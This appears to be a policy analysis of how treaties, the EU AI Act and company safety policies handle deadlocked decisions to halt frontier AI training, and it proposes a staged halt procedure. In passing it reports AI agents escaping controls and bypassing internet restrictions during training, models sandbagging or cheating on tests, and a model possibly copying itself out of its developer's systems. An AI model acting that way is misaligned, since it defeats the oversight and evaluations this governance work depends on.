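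The rule for discovered runs is stricter. A state that finds a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the run can resume only if the technical body approves. The treaty itself imposes the duty to halt, so Council members have no order to veto. This is the draft's strongest protection against deadlock, but it depends on the state admitting what it has found.

Owners must also switch off their chips if the technical body concludes that it can't verify that the chips are free of prohibited work. But the body must first reach that conclusion, and the general veto over its decisions appears to apply. Under the draft, chip sales between members are approved by default and sales to outsiders are refused, unless someone finds a reason to decide otherwise.

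### What applies while a veto is pending

The draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions but sets no deadline for using it and doesn't specify what happens in the meantime. A pause order probably takes effect at once and ends if a member vetoes it, since the technical body "can issue an order" without asking anyone first. The draft could also be read to mean that the order has no force until both members have had a chance to object, in which case the developer's government would prefer never to answer.

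Even on the first reading, a pause might last only minutes, because the government whose company is running the training has the strongest reason to veto the order and can do so immediately.

A member whose training run is paused also has a reason to veto the pause quickly. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions, and these seem to include a decision that a paused run is safe. Suppose the technical body pauses an American run. If the United States vetoes the order, training continues. If it accepts the pause for a week while experts examine the model, and they find it safe, China can veto their decision and keep the run stopped. A cautious American government that would otherwise accept a week's pause may therefore veto it.

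The 30-day rule for emergencies has a similar gap. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip clusters that require monitoring or the limits on research. For example, if a new algorithm made training much more efficient, the Director-General could lower the threshold for banned training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, and a planned run of 5 × 10^23 would have to wait. If the United States disliked the change, it could restore the old limit just by withholding its approval for 30 days.

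The clause on emergency changes mentions the veto only for the period after the thirtieth day, which suggests that members can't veto a change before then. But the general clause lets members veto any decision by the technical body, and if it applies here, they could also veto an emergency change during the first 30 days. The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue the same change on day 31.

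All of this requires a Director-General. The Council appoints one for four years, presumably by consensus, and the draft has no rule for a vacancy. A member that wanted to prevent emergency changes could therefore block every candidate, as the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

### When the Executive Council stays deadlocked

A deadlock over a suspected violation could have far more serious results than a delay. Any state may raise a concern, and the accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can rule on it, but has no deadline for doing so. Either of the Council's two members can block a ruling or a challenge inspection.

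Article XII then lets a state act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The state may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member can block a finding against itself.

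A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the government most alarmed by the question. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such measures anyway, and that an explicit rule deters violations and allows limits on the use of force. The prospect of an attack might also make a government more reluctant to veto a pause. But the draft defines neither "credible evidence" nor how imminent the danger must be, and a state that misjudged a rival's training run could start a war. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. That hope is weak because the Council has no deadline and either member can block a ruling.

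They also mention a default that hardware could enforce. Manufacturers could build chips that keep working only if several governments regularly renew their licences. If any one government refused, the chips would stop without a vote or an inspection. The draft does not adopt this idea, which would also let a government switch off a rival's harmless computers during an unrelated dispute.

### A five-year agreement with an unclear end

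Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until governments agree to relax them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes an agreement that ends after five years. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign it, and that it caps the computing power used to train an AI system. During the five years, a new organization works out relaxation conditions, which AI development must meet before the cap rises. The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The signatories then have to accept them.

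If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke doesn't address what happens if they can't agree on that either. His proposal starts from the agreement ending after five years, so the natural reading is that it lapses and the cap on training ends. But he also lists termination as an option, which could mean the limits continue until the parties choose it. A treaty would have to settle this, because the two readings give opposite results once the five years are over.

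If the agreement lapses unless it is extended, the signatories that worry least about AI have the stronger position. If an extension needed all 33 votes, from 32 NATO members and China, one government could end the limits for everyone. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a bad fallback makes people accept worse offers. Similarly, governments that feared an uncapped race would agree to weak conditions for relaxing the limits rather than have no conditions.

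Finke acknowledges that companies confident of a lapse could use the last years to prepare for faster development, and that the end date would give lobbyists a target. He still thinks a fixed period has advantages, because everyone can verify when it ends and governments are used to such clauses.

He suggests a variation in which a named subset of signatories could approve the move to the next phase, so that a small country couldn't hold up conditions for relaxing the limits that the major powers had accepted. He doesn't specify whether the same subset could also extend the limits. If it couldn't, the variation would help signatories relax the cap on schedule but wouldn't help them keep it in place.

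Older arms treaties have used both expiry and continuation as defaults. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was set to expire unless the two governments extended it. They extended it once, and it has since ended. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted warships, continued after an initial period until a signatory gave two years' notice. Japan's notice eventually ended it. This rule kept the limits in force when governments disagreed, but any one government could still end them for everyone.

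The same is partly true of both AI proposals, because each allows withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest known construction of a large data centre. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A default that keeps limits in place therefore binds an unwilling state only for the notice period, unless others can enforce what it promised to do on leaving.

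Few other proposals address the question. Finke notes that researchers have concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end. One exception is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It proposes that whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stop certain work and notify competitors, who would stop related work too. Developers would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. Disagreement about whether a model had reached them would presumably prolong the pause.

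### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a default for models whose capabilities are uncertain. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities", so the Act classifies it as a model with systemic risk. That threshold is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The Act allows training to continue, but the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

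The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. With this notification, the provider can argue under Article 52 that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the Commission must reject insufficient arguments.

The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. The model therefore stays in the stricter category until the Commission decides otherwise. This resembles Ayres and Gertner's penalty default, since the provider must disclose information to escape the presumption. The duties are also light enough that some providers may not bother to contest the presumption.

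Below 10^25 operations the default is reversed, and a model stays outside the category unless it demonstrably has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation if it has new reasons. In both cases a single institution decides, so disagreement among the member states can't leave the question open as it did with glyphosate. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market, but this power doesn't let it stop training in California or Shenzhen.

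### How companies act when they cannot tell

A company can act without a vote, but its tests can still be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. Anthropic therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required.

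This followed from Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic therefore gained nothing by leaving the tests inconclusive. The rule was also fairly easy to follow, because the company had the safeguards ready and could release the model on schedule.

OpenAI faced a similar question about hacking in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety rules. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days later. Until then, the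 company had let some work continue without treating the model as safe.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a stricter default for a model confirmed to have crossed the Critical threshold, requiring the company to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

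The companies' longer training pauses in 2026 had other causes, mainly incidents in which AI agents had escaped their controls or attacked outside systems.

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
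| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From September, with no end date |

*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's two August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its own. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on the 20th. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A continued pause is therefore the default, but OpenAI alone decides when it is confident enough, and no outside body could have prolonged any of these pauses.

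Anthropic weakened its own default in version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, by dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable in a close race, since stopping alone may let a less careful rival get ahead. But if two developers are level and both follow the new rule, neither pauses, even if both lack adequate safeguards.

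## Which default suits an undecided AI halt finding

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody else had to agree. A council of governments would have to choose its default before any dispute began, since members deadlocked over a system are unlikely to agree on what to do with it in the meantime. The default with the fewest drawbacks is probably a short provisional halt while inspectors test the system, after which a small panel decides if the council is still deadlocked. The case for it depends on how often the systems that cause deadlock are dangerous, how much is lost during a halt and whether governments would obey one.

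### Five defaults and who gains by stalling

In the imagined council, a halt finding needs 14 of 21 votes within 30 days. Nine members support it, seven oppose it and five stay silent. The agreement could apply any of five defaults to this deadlock.

| Default | Who gains by stalling | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Opponents of a halt | All five silent members, to reach 14 votes for a halt |
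| Training stops until 14 members clear the system | Supporters of a halt | All five silent members and two supporters |
| A provisional halt applies for the 30 days and lapses unless 14 members renew it | Opponents, once they have sat out the halt | All five silent members |
| A provisional halt lasts until 11 members end it | Supporters | Four of the five silent members |
| A panel of five experts decides | Whichever side expects to win there | Three of the five experts |

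A provisional halt that lapses only delays training by a month, which is useful if somebody spends that month finding out whether the system is dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recommends that emergency orders against AI systems expire after a short period unless the authority makes a fresh case for them. Each order would also give reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and state who certifies that the company has met them. The American Clean Air Act offers a precedent. It lets the environmental regulator issue some emergency orders without going to court first, but only for up to 60 days.

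However, a regulator can renew its own order, while the council would need 14 votes each time. Any of the five silent members could ask for something in return for its vote, as Hungary did when EU sanctions on Russia came up for renewal.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would create something closer to a halt that lasts until someone ends it. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI system. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming.

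Only a transfer to the expert panel is sure to produce a judgement about the system itself. But someone still has to decide whether training may run while the experts work, so the transfer has to be combined with one of the other defaults.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Any default will sometimes be wrong. Training may continue although the system has crossed the threshold, or stop although it has not. Let p be the probability that the system has crossed it, L the loss from continuing if it has, and C the cost of halting if it has not. The expected loss from continuing is pL and the expected cost of halting is (1 − p)C, so the council should halt when

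pL > (1 − p)C.

At p = 0.2, for example, a halt is worthwhile if 0.2L is more than 0.8C, which means L must be more than four times C. All the numbers used with the rule are illustrative, because nobody has measured p, L or C for a real system.

Engineers use the same rule to decide whether an automated system should act by itself or pass a case to someone else. *Removable Defects* (2026), which credits the rule to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, emphasizes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". Scientists can estimate p by testing an AI system, but they can't work out from the tests how high p must be to justify a halt, because that depends on L and C, which governments will judge differently. Two governments could therefore agree on every test result and still vote on opposite sides. One that thinks L is a thousand times C should want a halt whenever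 p is above 0.1 per cent, while one that thinks L is only twice C should want p to be above a third.

### How deadlock changes the probability

The default applies only when the council is deadlocked, so p must be the probability that a crossing has occurred given a deadlock. Suppose the council considers 100 suspected crossings, of which 20 are real. If real crossings usually produce clear test results, members will agree about most of them and deadlock more often over false alarms. Say they deadlock over six of the 20 real crossings (30 per cent) and 48 of the 80 false alarms (60 per cent). Six of the 54 deadlocks then involve a real crossing, so p falls from 0.2 to about 0.11, and L must exceed 8C to justify a halt.

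Governments with a stake in the outcome could reverse this pattern by stalling mainly when the system has crossed the threshold. With the two rates swapped, the council deadlocks over 12 of the real crossings and 24 of the false alarms. The probability that a deadlocked case is a real crossing rises to 12 in 36, or 0.33, and L only has to exceed 2C.

Whether deadlock is more likely to be a sign of danger or of harmlessness depends partly on the default. If training continues by default, the developer's allies have the most reason to stall when the evidence suggests the system is dangerous, because they might then lose a vote, so deadlock is a sign of danger. If training stops by default, the developer's rivals have the most reason to stall when the evidence suggests the system is safe, so deadlock is a sign of harmlessness.

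This creates a problem for the drafters, because each default can encourage deadlocks in which the other would have been better. Suppose L is five times C. If the default lets training continue, stalling by the developer's allies could raise p to 0.33, at which point the council should halt it. If the default stops training, stalling by rivals could lower p to 0.11, at which point training should continue. With these values of p, the problem arises whenever L is between 2C and 8C.

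The argument depends on the stalling members knowing more about the system than the others do, and often they won't. They may be waiting for instructions, or the council may agree on p but disagree about L and C. Either way, the deadlock is no evidence about the system, and p stays at 0.2. Still, the problem is a reason to base the final outcome on a test result or an expert decision rather than on the council's failure to act.

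### How long a halt is worth its cost

Both L and C change with the length of the halt. A one-day halt costs a developer little more than a day's use of its computers. After some months, customers and staff may have left and a competitor may have caught up, so each further day costs more.

Each further day of a halt tends to bring less benefit. Inspectors presumably run the most informative tests first, and once they have finished, they may learn nothing from another week of waiting. If the developer then resumes the same training, the halt has mostly postponed the loss. L should therefore include only the loss that a halt of the proposed length would prevent.

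The council can apply the error-cost rule to each extra day. In this invented example, C rises by one unit a day for a month and by two units a day after that.

| Days of the halt | Extra loss prevented per day if the system has crossed | Extra cost per day if it has not | Worth continuing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 10 | 1 | 9 per cent |
| 15 to 30 | 5 | 1 | 17 per cent |
| 31 onwards | 2 | 2 | 50 per cent |

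The halt should last 14 days if p is 0.11, and 30 days if p is 0.2 or 0.33. Only new evidence that a crossing was more likely than not would justify extending it. A short halt is therefore easier to defend than a long one or none, provided the early days are the most useful.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a related question, how a pause affects the total risk from AI development. In its model, a month of pause reduces the risk more if developers devote more of their effort to safety during it, and at some points in development it doesn't reduce the risk at all. When the limit on monthly risk allowed a pause at any time in the first 17 months, the best time to start was a little after nine months, which lowered the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. Under a stricter limit that ruled out starting before month 13.5, the reduction was 43.2 points.

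The figures depend on the scenario chosen and describe a whole programme of AI development, so they can't be used to set the length of a halt on one training run. But they support requiring safety tests during the halt. Without that requirement, a halt might delay the developer by a month and leave the council no better informed.

### Getting both sides to show their evidence

Perez observes that AI companies design the tests of their own models and interpret the results. A default halt would work as a penalty default, giving the developer a reason to share those results. The incentive is weaker if the halt will lapse in a month, since the developer can hand over documents slowly until then.

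The accuser should also have a reason to disclose what it knows. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known. Both models were fully available again on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the method.

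That order covered the use of finished models rather than their training, but the incentives were similar. Anthropic wanted its product back and produced a remedy in less than three weeks. The government already had the restriction it wanted and never had to publish its reasons. A council could avoid this by ending a provisional halt if the accuser missed a fixed deadline for giving the inspectors its evidence.

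### False and hostile complaints

When a complaint alone can stop training, a government can use one to delay a rival's company. The risk is greatest if training stops until 14 members clear the system, because the accuser then needs only seven others to withhold their votes. Requiring only 11 votes to end the halt makes this harder, and an expiry date limits the delay. Fines might discourage some abusive complaints, but a government may think a month's delay to a competitor is worth the fine.

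People can also stage evidence. Finke warns that if an agreement relaxed its limits only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Similarly, a rival might provoke an incident with a developer's system and then report it.

Tying the halt to a published test that inspectors can repeat would help. Companies' own rules are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's promise to pause at 25 per cent, and suggested that the company link the promise to clear thresholds and develop a process for pausing. A vague threshold is worse in a treaty, where a hostile government may interpret it.

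### What a government can undo

A wrongful halt is usually easier to reverse than a wrongful decision to continue. The developer can save the model and later resume from the saved copy. A later vote might not be able to undo a decision to continue, because the model could already be out of the developer's control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a sufficiently powerful model could copy itself out of the company's computers before its training was complete.

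Halts can do lasting harm too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast. An AI company that missed a generation of models might not recover either, even if inspectors later found nothing wrong.

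A stopped system can also remain dangerous. In 2013 a parked oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Firefighters had shut down the locomotive after a small fire, without realizing that it was supplying the air brakes. The saved copy of a halted AI model still needs protection from theft, which an order that only stops training doesn't provide.

Rapid AI progress makes both mistakes more harmful. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. A 39-day halt would use up almost a fifth of that lead if Chinese companies kept working. But if training continued, a system could gain dangerous abilities in those 39 days and do damage before the council voted. The time limit should therefore be short, and training should stop near the start of the procedure rather than at the end.

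### The case for letting training continue

Governments that oppose a default halt can argue that whoever wants to stop an activity should have to persuade the others. If only nine of 21 members are convinced, a default halt lets a minority deprive everyone of a possibly useful system. A US court reasoned similarly when it blocked the 2010 drilling ban as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

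A default that lets silence halt an AI system may also discourage countries from joining the agreement. Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country led China by at least a year and intended to keep that lead. A government with this policy is unlikely to join an agreement under which other countries' silence could stop its best system. According to Finke, states are also more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs.

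The risk that a false halt drives a member out of the agreement belongs in C. If that risk is 5 per cent for each false halt, and losing the member costs 100 times as much as the halt itself, C becomes six times as large. At p = 0.2, L would then have to be more than 24 times the original cost of the halt, instead of four times.

Members can deadlock even when the evidence is strong, because eight of them can block a finding whatever the tests show. People in charge of an operation already under way also tend to let it continue. Perez cites a study of airline pilots, who are supposed to break off a landing if the approach is unstable but do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

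Governments may also hesitate to stop their own industries. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on the 11th and the European regulator on the 12th. The United States, where Boeing is based, grounded it on the 13th, after all the other main regulators. They all acted before investigators had established the cause.

The concern about participation is harder to answer. A default that lets training continue might persuade a reluctant state to sign, but only because it gives up the halt in the cases that state would dispute. A halt with a firm end date is a more promising concession, since the state can work out its maximum loss in advance.

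### The case for stopping by default

Scher and colleagues argue for caution about AI development as a whole because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and the worst outcome, human extinction, would be permanent. They cite many experts' estimates of around a 10 per cent chance that future AI causes extinction, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Under that standard, uncertainty is a reason to wait, and developers have to make the case for going ahead.

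Some older safety rules treated silence as a sign of danger. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway warned drivers of an obstruction with small explosive charges on the track. A driver who set one off had to stop, then assume danger if no further signal came. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar default for a US government AI project, which would need a positive safety case to pass each checkpoint.

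If L includes extinction, even a very small p seems to justify a halt, but the same reasoning would justify a halt after almost any accusation, including a false one. The general 10 per cent estimate doesn't help, because it covers all future AI, not the chance that one training run has crossed one threshold. A council that relied on it couldn't tell a serious complaint from a frivolous one.

L also has to be the loss that this particular halt prevents. If a competitor trains an equally dangerous system a few months later, stopping one developer prevents much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, which is why they want a worldwide limit that applies before training starts. They also accept that such a limit would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI and imposing costs on industry. Their argument is stronger for a limit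 that covers everyone than for stopping a single system indefinitely because the council cannot agree about it.

### A halt in stages

A staged procedure can stop training quickly without letting either side win by waiting. The version below lasts 42 days and specifies what happens when someone fails to act.

| Day | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports a test result above an agreed warning level, or a member complains | No procedure begins |
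| 1 to 3 | A named official checks that the report or complaint meets the formal requirements | A deputy takes over on day 2, and the halt begins on day 3 if neither has replied |
| 3 | Training stops, and the developer secures the saved model and its records | The state where the computers are must cut off the training |
| 10 | The developer and the accuser give inspectors their evidence | Each day the developer is late moves all later dates back a day, while a complaint lapses if the accuser is late |
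| 17 | Inspectors publish the result of agreed tests | A standby laboratory reports by day 20 |
| 21 | The council votes, with 14 votes needed to confirm a halt finding or to clear the system | The question goes to a panel of five |
| 35 | The panel decides by majority | Substitutes replace missing experts and have until day 42 |
| 42 | The provisional halt ends if there is still no decision | If the tests put the system above the threshold, the halt continues until 11 members end it |

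The warning level on day 0 should be lower than the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such a gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that require a pause, so that reports arrive before a system becomes dangerous. The official on days 1 to 3 doesn't judge whether the system is dangerous. This limits the argument over whether a complaint is valid, a question the Iran snapback left to the governments in dispute.

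Suppose a member complains about a system and provides a test result above the warning level. The official confirms the complaint on day 2 and training stops on day 3. The developer hands over its evidence four days late, so the inspectors report on day 21 and the council votes on day 25. It splits as before, with nine members in favour of a halt finding, seven for clearing the system and five silent. Neither side has the 14 votes it needs, so the question goes to the panel, which has two weeks to decide.

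The secretariat draws the five experts by lot from a list that the members approved when they joined, leaving out citizens of the accuser's and the developer's countries. Because the draw happens only after the council deadlocks, neither side knows in advance who will sit on the panel. That makes stalling less attractive, although governments could still fight over the list.

The agreement also has to specify how sure the experts must be. If the members accept that L is four times C, the panel should uphold the halt whenever it puts the probability of a crossing above 20 per cent. Without a set standard, the experts might ask whether a crossing is more likely than not, which would be right only if L and C were equal. Finke warns that governments could resent an expert body that weighed the risks of AI for them. If the treaty fixes the standard of proof, governments do that weighing themselves,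 and the experts only have to judge whether the probability of a crossing exceeds the threshold.

A majority of five experts should be more reliable than one expert. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But if all five rely on the same faulty test, they will probably make the same mistake, and asking five is little better than asking one.

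If the panel upholds the halt, its decision has the same effect as a council vote, and the panel must state what the developer has to do before training can resume. If the panel clears the system, a new complaint about the same system needs new evidence. Otherwise a rival could file repeated complaints and reduce the developer's lead by 39 days each time.

### Where the procedure would fail

The design assumes that inspectors can learn something useful in the first two and a half weeks. Perez cites research in which language models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and a 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat. Developers might also train a model to do well on the known tests without making it safer. If the tests can't distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one, p doesn't change and the halt only delays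 the decision.

It also assumes that the state where the computers are will enforce the halt, since a panel of five scientists cannot compel the United States or China. Chips that need regularly renewed licences could stop the training without that state's help, but only if whoever controlled the renewals followed the panel's decision.

The inspectors must also know about every copy of the system. Otherwise, a developer could obey the order at one data centre and continue from a saved copy at another. A developer could also start a new run different enough to fall outside the order. The halt should therefore cover copies and close successors, although governments will argue about what counts as close.

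Vacancies are a smaller threat here than at the WTO, because the agreement names a deputy, a standby laboratory and a list of experts in advance. But the list will shrink as people retire or take jobs with AI companies, and a member could block every replacement. If the list fell below five names, the panel could not sit to resolve a council deadlock, and the test result would determine the outcome on day 42.

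Three days may also be too long, because some harms could unfold within hours, before an official has read the complaint. For those cases the developer's own technical staff would need the authority to stop a run at once, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and the treaty could protect them from dismissal for using it. This would work only if the staff recognized the danger themselves and were willing to stop their employer's most expensive project.
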